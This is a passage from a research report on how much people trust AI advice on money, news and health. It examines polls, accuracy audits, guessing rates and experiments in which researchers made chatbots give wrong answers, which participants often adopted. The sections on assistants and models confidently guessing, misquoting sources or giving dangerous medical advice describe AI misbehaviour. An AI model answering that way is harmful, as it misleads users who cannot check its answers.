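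Commercial polls find far more trust. BestMoney's *Americans Are Asking AI for Money Advice* (2026) reports that 82% of Americans trust AI for financial information and guidance. El Issa's *Data* gives the results of a Harris Poll survey commissioned by NerdWallet, a personal finance website, in which 45% of 2,003 US adults said they would trust chatbots to give them good personal finance advice. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* describes a survey by the bank TD in which 62% trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations on its own.

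| Account of the survey | What people were judging | Share who trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp (Gallup) | AI's expertise in managing money | About 30% |
| El Issa (Harris Poll) | Whether chatbots would give them good personal finance advice | 45% |
| American Banker (TD) | AI as a source of honest, reliable information | 62% |
| American Banker (TD) | AI making financial recommendations autonomously | 18% |
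| BestMoney | AI for financial information and guidance | 82% |

### Where the 82% comes from

The two TD figures come from the same survey but differ by 44 points, which shows how much wording matters. BestMoney's headline result uses the phrase "information and guidance", which covers anything from the definition of an index fund to advice on whether to sell one. Someone who trusts a chatbot only for definitions could truthfully agree. Gallup asked about expertise in managing money, a stronger claim that many of the same people might reject.

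BestMoney's sample also leaned towards people who are comfortable online. PLANADVISER's *Nearly Half of Adults Praise 'Superior' AI Finance Information* reports that BestMoney surveyed 1,252 adults through Prolific, the same site that Enock and Margetts used. Of these adults, 58% had used AI for financial information or guidance, compared with 26% in the NerdWallet poll. Gallup's figures imply 13 or 14% over the past year.

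It is also unclear which group the 82% is a share of. BestMoney's two-sentence account of its method does not give the wording of the questions or the number of people who answered each one. BestMoney reports that 58% of Americans have used AI for financial guidance and that 76% of Americans have acted on such guidance. These cannot both be shares of everyone surveyed, because more people would then have acted on the advice than had asked for it. The 76% must be a share of users or of some other subgroup. If the 82% is also a share of users, and nobody else trusted AI, it amounts to about 48% of the full sample, which is close to NerdWallet's 45%.

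Sponsors have commercial interests on both sides. BestMoney earns commission from the brands it lists, and its article ends by recommending comparison sites such as its own. Edward Jones sells the services of human advisers, and its survey found that people trust them. Gallup's figures are more credible because they come from a larger, random sample with a published margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. They are the best available estimate of how much American adults trust AI's financial expertise, though they would probably be higher if Gallup had asked only about basic information.

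### Why people use AI they say they don't trust

Use has grown quickly despite these doubts. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half use chatbots and a quarter use them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, though some of the rise may be due to a change in Pew's question wording.

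Trust and use are easier to reconcile when both refer to the same task. In the UK and the US, few people get news from chatbots, and that use did not grow between 2025 and 2026. Overall use of AI did grow, but much of it requires little trust. A person can judge a redrafted email by reading it, unlike an answer about inheritance tax. In the DSIT survey, 58% of generative AI users had used it to write or edit documents, the most common activity, while 16% had sought support with legal or financial issues.

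People also choose AI for reasons other than accuracy. In the NerdWallet poll, half of those who had asked a chatbot about money wanted a quick answer, 28% wanted one without judgement, and 22% said it was cheaper than asking a human expert. Speed was the most common reason for using AI in the BestMoney poll, at 63%, according to Financial Planning's *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance*. Only 29% gave the quality of the advice as a reason, even though 82% trusted AI. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach at once over a better one that takes more effort. Outside working hours, a human expert may not be available.

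Some people read AI answers without choosing to use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read AI search summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. The 60% is more than the share who use chatbots. Gallup found that 73% of people seeking guidance did their own internet research and only 18% used AI, but some of those who did internet research probably read AI summaries without counting them as AI advice.

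How much people worry about AI in general does not reliably predict what they think of its answers. In the Pew survey, 40% of adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults despite using AI more. Yet about three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots make them less informed. In the Oxford survey, 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both.

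Familiarity with AI does not make people comfortable with every use of it. Consumer Reports found that 47% of people who had recently used a chatbot were very comfortable with AI giving them driving directions, compared with 25% of other people. For an algorithm that sets insurance premiums using data from their car, the figures were 6% and 4%.

### Reported gains and losses

Several commercial polls also asked whether AI's financial advice had worked. In the NerdWallet poll, 39% of people who had acted on a chatbot's advice said it had improved their finances the most recent time, 29% said it had hurt them and 32% said it had made no difference. These percentages are based on about 134 people, because 496 of the 2,003 adults surveyed had asked a chatbot about money and 27% of those had acted on the answer. In a random sample of that size, the ten-point difference between gains and losses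 would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the poll can't establish that gains were more common. About 27 of the 134 people (20%) said they acted straight away, without asking anything further or checking.

Other polls are hard to interpret. Financial Planning reports that, in a Credit Karma poll of people who seek financial advice from generative AI, 80% said it had improved their financial situation and 52% said it had led them to a poor decision or mistake. At least 32% must have said both, which is possible if the mistakes were small or the improvements came from other advice. It also cites a poll by the professional services platform Pearl.com, in which 20% of people had acted on AI's financial advice and 19% had lost $100 or more by following it. The 19% could be a share of everyone surveyed, in which case nearly everyone who acted on the advice lost that much, or a share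 of those who acted on it, in which case fewer than 4% of respondents did.

People cannot observe what would have happened without the advice. This is the main difficulty with these reports, and larger samples would not solve it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to clear his credit card debt, follows its plan and owes less a year later. He may credit the chatbot even if he also had a pay rise and would have cleared the debt faster with a different plan. Luck and slow feedback also distort these reports, just as they make any financial advice hard to judge.

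These polls show that some people act on AI's financial advice and that some believe it has harmed them, but not whether the advice helps on average or how often it is wrong. People may not be able to tell either, since 49% of Americans in the NerdWallet poll said they were not confident they could judge whether a chatbot's financial advice was accurate.

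## How accurate the answers are, and how accurate people think they are

Testers are better placed than ordinary users to judge a chatbot's answers, because they choose the questions and have time to check the replies. But the error rates they report vary widely. Within a single audit of news answers, the rates ranged from 9% to 76%, depending on the question, the assistant and what the graders counted as an error.

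### How testers grade answers

The cheapest way to measure accuracy is to ask a fixed set of questions with known answers. A program puts the same questions to every model and marks the replies, so testers can compare dozens of models. The questions need short, settled answers, which rules out much of what people ask about their own lives. They also go out of date. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* by putting 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC News stories to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Because search engines index the BBC well, the researchers expect chatbots to do worse with less prominent sources.

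Open questions need expert graders, because a program comparing answers with a key would probably not notice when a missing caveat makes an otherwise accurate answer misleading. The UK consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, assessed the answers, and warned that some of the advice could prove costly. Grading by hand is slow, though, and the models have often changed by the time the results come out.

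Some testers also audit sources by checking whether the pages an answer cites support its claims. This doesn't establish whether the claims are true. A chatbot can give the right date but link to a page that doesn't mention it, or accurately repeat a page that is out of date. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes an answer about bird flu in which Microsoft's Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 as its source for saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

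### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely used question set, tests factual recall and measures what models do when they don't know the answer. It has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model gains points for a right answer, loses points for a wrong one and scores zero for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) chose this scoring to discourage guessing, which Kalai and colleagues blame on ordinary tests.

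The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The setting may matter too, since Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort.

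The 59% rate is a share of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. If it answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on 59% of the other 30, or about 18. On an easier set where it got 95 right, the same rate would produce about three wrong answers. For the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could already answer, so the remaining ones are harder than much of what people ask at home.

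A low guessing rate does not make a model's answers more reliable either. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must get about 12% wrong. The table compares this model with an invented one that knows much less but usually declines to answer when unsure.

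| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Declined or partly answered | 9 | 54 |
| Guessing rate | 12 of 21 (57%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Wrong, out of all right and wrong answers | 12 of 91 (13%) | 6 of 46 (13%) |

The two models have very different guessing rates, but a full answer from either has the same 13% chance of being wrong. The cautious model makes half as many mistakes but leaves more than half the questions unanswered. Something similar may explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates on the test, at 8%.

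Guessing has become less common in some models. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its guessing rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%, but the two Astra figures may not be comparable because Artificial Analysis changed the question set in October.

### The audit of news answers

Chatbots that search the web can look up what they don't remember, so a recall test is a poor guide to how they handle current events. In one of the largest international audits of news answers, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the assistants 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and requested that they use its reporting where possible. Journalists then graded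 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one. They marked an issue as significant if, for example, an inaccuracy could materially mislead a reader.

The EBU found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI news answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and an answer could fail on sourcing by giving no link, even if every fact in it was right. Significant problems with facts or quotations affected 20%. The 45% figure is therefore not the share of answers that are wrong, though many people have since quoted it that way.

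The ranking of the assistants also depends on which type of problem is counted. The last column below covers factual accuracy but not misquotation, and is calculated from the EBU's published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

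Gemini did worst overall and best on facts. A reader who wanted to follow up the sources would have had good reason to avoid it, while one who wanted only the facts had no such reason. (Gemini did misquote people more often than the others, which brings the four assistants close together when facts and quotations are combined.)

The audit partly repeated a BBC test of the same four assistants from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the organisers had to choose the later questions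 further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories still unfolding, which are difficult for assistants.

These results come from older models. The broadcasters collected their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models several times. The EBU was still using the 45% figure when it called for tighter AI governance in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. The data were more than a year old by then.

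The graders also had an interest in the result, because they worked for news organisations that compete with the assistants for readers and want regulators to act. The EBU reduced this problem by hiding the assistants' names and having project teams check the evidence for every significant issue. But nobody graded human-written answers to the same standard, so the audit cannot show whether assistants make more mistakes than people do.

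### Why no single error rate covers every use

Leaving sourcing aside, the subject of a question made more difference than the choice of assistant. Only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Assistants had the most trouble with changing numbers, complicated timelines and disputed opinions. Several named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his successor was elected, and one of these also gave the date of Francis's death.

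Error rates can also differ between products, even when the same company makes them. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested how AI products handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Someone who trusts a chatbot on such stories would therefore be wrong to trust an AI summary as much, even though it looks much like a chatbot's answer.

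The accuracy of an answer can also depend on where the reader lives and when they ask. Researchers at the UK charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its fact-checkers graded the answers to 22 of the questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many questions got reliable answers and that no model repeated the main false claims on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. However, several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so the same answer could be right for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland. Some models also gave materially different answers to the same question at different times, so a person who checked a chatbot once and found it right could still get a wrong answer the next day.

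Questions about money combine several of these difficulties because rules vary by country and change from year to year, so tests of AI financial advice need separate treatment.

### How accurate people think an answer is

A user sees one answer at a time and rarely knows any of these rates. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested how well people in that position judge accuracy. They gave language models multiple-choice and short-answer questions and measured each model's internal confidence. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. They then showed participants the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right.

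Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the probability the model assigns to them. If a model assigns a 60% probability of being right to each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right, it is well calibrated on those questions. If people who read the model's explanations put the chance at 80%, they overestimate its accuracy by 20 points, even though the model's internal estimate is more accurate.

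When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. This second weakness is arguably more serious, because someone who rates every answer 20 points too high could correct for it by trusting every answer a little less, but that would not help them pick out the wrong ones.

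Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers may take length, like polished prose, as a sign of knowledge. Changing the wording to reflect the model's confidence narrowed both gaps, so it is one of several possible remedies for over-reliance.

This finding can be consistent with the surveys, in which many people express only moderate trust in chatbots, because the surveys measured trust in chatbots in general, while Steyvers and colleagues asked about a particular answer with an explanation attached. A person can believe that chatbots often make mistakes and still find a particular answer convincing because nothing in it looks like a mistake. The news auditors describe how this happens. They asked 3,113 questions, including some on local stories, and the assistants refused only 17. Broadcasters complained that a confident tone and polished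 structure made weak answers look authoritative.

Many users seem to know they have this difficulty. The EBU cites research in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. Asking people how often they notice errors is less informative, because they can only report the errors they catch. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* notes that younger Americans are more likely to say they see inaccurate news from chatbots, but they may just see more AI answers.

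The experiments used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the size of the gap between actual and perceived accuracy may have changed. A more accurate model would narrow the gap even if people kept giving the same estimates. The participants also had no personal stake in the answers, and their estimates measured trust rather than reliance.

### When a good model gives poor help

A medical trial led by researchers at Oxford shows that people using an accurate chatbot can do worse than the chatbot does alone, for reasons that arise before they decide whether to trust its answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to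 calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The difference was smaller for choosing the right action, which the models alone did in 56.3% of cases and people using them did in fewer than 44.2%. People with a chatbot did no better on either measure than the control group, most of whom could use an ordinary web search.

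The conversations suggest two reasons for the drop of 60 percentage points. First, people often left out details that the models needed, as patients do, so the models gave worse answers than they had given to the full text. Second, people often failed to use good suggestions. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations or more, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. A chatbot might offer several possibilities, and the person had to decide which fitted. Over-reliance cannot explain the drop, because participants would have named a relevant condition almost every time if they had pasted in the whole scenario and copied the answer.

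Small differences in what people typed could also change the models' advice. Two participants sent similar descriptions of symptoms that pointed to a bleed around the brain. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Following that advice would have put the second person in danger, though a fuller or slightly different message might have produced the right answer.

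Researchers who recorded only the final answers might have wrongly blamed the users' trust or the models' knowledge. A warning that chatbots make mistakes would not help a person who forgot to mention a stiff neck, and it might make someone else discard a correct suggestion. More medical knowledge would not help much either, since the models already recognised almost every condition from a complete description. A chatbot that asked about the missing symptoms might help more.

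All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out symptoms they did not have, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. Even so, the result undermines a common way of estimating reliability, because Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical question sets nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do. A test score measures how a model responds to the tester's wording, and most people's first message contains less information than an exam question.

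### Why rare errors can be harder to catch

As models improve, users should see fewer wrong answers. The EBU warns that trust may rise as error rates fall, and that the remaining errors can still do serious harm. Users may also be less likely to notice each one.

Part of the reason is the time it takes to check. Suppose verifying an answer takes two minutes. If one answer in five is wrong, a person who checks every answer finds an error every ten minutes on average, so checking is clearly worthwhile. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes more than three hours of checking on average. Most people would give up long before that, which is reasonable for low-stakes questions.

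People who do keep checking AI answers may get worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading an explanation is a different task, so these rates won't carry over, but a reader who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty answers is probably less suspicious of the next one.

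The errors that remain may also be less obvious. Many readers would have noticed the wrong pope in the news audit, but far fewer would have questioned Perplexity's statement that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law does not regulate it. If developers fix the conspicuous mistakes first, users will no longer see the errors that used to remind them to be careful.

None of this makes a less accurate assistant safer. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and the user catches half, ten errors get through, compared with one if a single answer is wrong and the user misses it. The more accurate assistant's advantage could disappear if growing trust leads people to ask it about more important things. Ten uncaught errors about train times might waste a few hours of someone's time, whereas one about a pension transfer could cost them their savings.

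## Experiments in which the AI is made to give wrong answers

An accurate assistant gives few wrong answers, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. Some researchers therefore make the AI err on purpose. They choose at random which questions it gets right, so a difference in people's results must come from the AI's answers and not from harder questions or less able people. But the AI then errs far more often than usual, as in the hotel review experiment, and the participants are not told this.

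In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three such experiments with 1,372 people. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In an invented puzzle of the same kind, a cup and saucer cost £11 together, and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. How much is the saucer? The tempting answer is £1, but then the cup would cost £11 and the pair £12. The right answer is 50p, which takes a little effort to find, though anyone who can add can check it.

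In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a university laboratory and another 238 had a chat window with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they could use or ignore. Shaw and Nave had given the model hidden instructions. If a participant asked about the puzzle on the screen, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation and no sign of doubt. It answered everything else normally.

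People with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the assistant's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

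Access to the AI also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with access rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident than the rest.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, they looked at every case in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They classed 73.2% of these as surrender, because the person gave the AI's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person overrode it and got the puzzle right. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

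Shaw and Nave did not use a judge-advisor design, so these labels are based only on the final answer. A participant who had already settled on £1 for the saucer and then saw £1 in the chat would count as having surrendered. This must have happened fairly often, because the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own.

Wrong answers from the assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles concerned, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If the wrong answers affected only the people who saw them, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted the assistant. People copied the wrong answer on 79.8% of those puzzles, so a rough estimate from the published figures is that a third of the copied answers replaced a right one. In the other cases, the person would probably have been wrong anyway. The 79.8% is therefore a poor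 measure of over-reliance in the strict sense of giving up a right answer, though a loss of 27 points is still large for people who would have solved fewer than half the puzzles alone.

### How accurate the assistant had to be

Participants with access to the assistant did better overall than those without it, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) sums up the results by saying that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." Their accuracy was 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. It was wrong on about half the puzzles, so they averaged about 51%, five points more than people scored alone. Even someone who copied the assistant's answer to every puzzle would have scored about 50%.

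The same figures show how accurate the assistant had to be for access to pay. If it is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people go on behaving as they did in the experiment, then

accuracy with access = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This equals 45.8 when *p* is 14.3/39.5, or about 0.36. So access would raise people's scores if the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is below 50% because a right answer helped more (25 points) than a wrong one hurt (14 points).

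If the assistant were usually right, people might consult it more and check it less, and each remaining error would then do more damage. This effect is limited, because even for someone who copies every answer, the threshold is their own accuracy, which was 45.8% on average. This calculation treats every puzzle as equally important and ignores whatever people might gain from solving puzzles themselves.

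### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the two later experiments, everyone had the assistant on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as a baseline. Study 2 involved 485 people, 228 of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the assistant and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it, so access to the assistant raised accuracy by five or six points with or without the limit.

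Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the assistant, but people followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6% without one. The limit did change the outcome when people rejected a wrong answer. In the pooled data, people under time pressure overrode the AI and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, and rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time. They may have had enough time to doubt the AI but not enough to find the right answer.

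Study 3 tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered to them. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they solved, and were told immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed wrong answers more often than they rejected them. Because the same people got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback helped.

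Pay with feedback also changes the break-even sum:

| | Accuracy alone | With right AI | With wrong AI | Share of right AI answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People with pay and feedback did better in every column, but they improved most when working alone, so an assistant that was right half the time was no longer much use to them. They averaged 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it. The 53% threshold is only a rough estimate, because the baseline comes from a single puzzle per person and its margin of error would allow a threshold from about 34% to 71%. Still, no single threshold applies to everyone, because people who make an effort and do well alone need a more accurate assistant.

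### Who followed the wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the pooled data, a person one standard deviation more trusting than average had 4.36 times the odds of surrendering rather than offloading. If an average person had a 75% chance of surrendering, the more trusting person's chance would be about 93%. But Shaw and Nave measured trust with a short questionnaire after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported trusting AI because they had just followed the assistant and noticed nothing wrong.

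People who scored higher on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, were less prone to surrender. From the same 75% starting point, scoring one standard deviation higher would lower the chance of surrender to about 58%. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, it would fall to about 53%. Neither result held up in every experiment, and in Study 2 neither trait reliably predicted whether people followed the assistant once they had consulted it. Fluid intelligence may protect people partly because those with more of it are better at puzzles and so more likely to know that the answer in the chat is wrong. Jones and colleagues give some support to the finding on need for cognition, having found that people low in it were easier to persuade.

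### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people answered correctly, but not whether they would rather have given no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details online, so the researchers expected a language model to make up answers. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

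In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. About a tenth of their requests failed, so in the later experiments the researchers showed one of three answers the model had given earlier. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, much like a search summary. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

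| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no pay | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, pay | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, pay | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
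| 4, pay | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". Across the conditions without pay, their accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without AI or pay, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and people got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%.

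Pay made people a little more careful. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 without pay. "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, and accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of pay on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no reliable evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. Under Study 3's payment rule, the average participant would still have lost more money with AI (36 cents over the six questions) than without it (about 3 cents).

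The accuracy figures depend partly on the marking. The correct answer for Monica's car was a blue Toyota Aygo, but the markers also accepted "a car". They did not accept "Fiat 500", which was one of the AI's answers. This probably exaggerates the harm on that question, because a vague guess could score a point when a precise answer copied from the AI did not. But two of the AI's 18 stored answers, a white team kit with blue trim and a green turtle, could earn a point because the markers accepted "white" and "green". Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%, about the same as the 7% to 11% scored by people with AI and no pay.

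Marcoccia and colleagues find this deference striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards advice. The comparison is loose, because no answer lies partway between a cat and a falcon, and a person with no idea what pet a character owns has no estimate of their own to defend.

### What participants could have known

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But that judges the decision by its result, and the participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions this model got wrong. Someone who had never seen the film about the turtle could reasonably believe what the AI said about the animal's colour.

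When participants were not paid for accuracy, a wrong guess was no worse for them than answering "I don't know", so even a doubtful suggestion was worth entering. When they were paid, guessing made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Participants in Study 2 who had both AI and pay rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so guessing was reasonable given their confidence, but that confidence was misplaced.

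The evidence is stronger for people who already had some idea of the answer. Participants in these experiments were randomly assigned to have AI or not, so both groups should have known about the same amount about the films. In Study 3, without pay, those with AI gave about 60% fewer right answers than those without, so many must have dropped an answer they knew or could have worked out. People who had seen the film could also have noticed that something was wrong, because one of the stored answers about Monica's car said that Monica Bellucci played her, when it was Paola Cortellesi.

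Shaw and Nave's participants also didn't know that the assistant had been made to give wrong answers. Someone who cautiously tested it on a different puzzle would have found that it worked normally and trusted it more. However, their puzzles were easy to check, so participants who failed to add up the price of a cup and saucer had less excuse than people who didn't know the colour of a cartoon turtle.

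In Study 3, Shaw and Nave partly answer the objection that people simply thought the AI was accurate. They reasoned that if people follow an assistant because they believe it is reliable, they should defer to it less when they are told which of their own answers are wrong. This feedback did reduce deference, but people still followed 57.7% of the AI's wrong answers. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because each participant had the assistant for only six puzzles and it gave wrong answers on about three. Someone who consulted it half the time would have seen one or two mistakes before the experiment ended. Longer experiments are needed to show whether people adjust as they see more of an assistant's record.

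Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best policy. They worry that people may not notice when they have deferred, or know why. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Shaw describes how someone might begin by delegating a task that AI does well, such as coding, and drift into relying on it for subjects where it is weaker. This is plausible, but a single session of seven puzzles cannot test it.

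There is also evidence that people do not accept everything an AI tells them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had a language model defend its moral recommendations with good reasons, absurd reasons or none at all. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd ones may have made the recommendations less persuasive. The wrong answers in the other two sets of experiments were all plausible, and fewer people would presumably have accepted an implausible one, such as a price of £400 for the saucer.

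### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The sums at stake were small in both sets of experiments, and people might check more carefully before moving a pension. But 10 cents a question was not trivial to these participants. Marcoccia and colleagues paid a basic fee of 30 pence, or roughly 40 cents, so six wrong answers would have cost more than the whole fee. Many people still followed the AI, though the researchers accept that larger sums or a risk to reputation might have had more effect.

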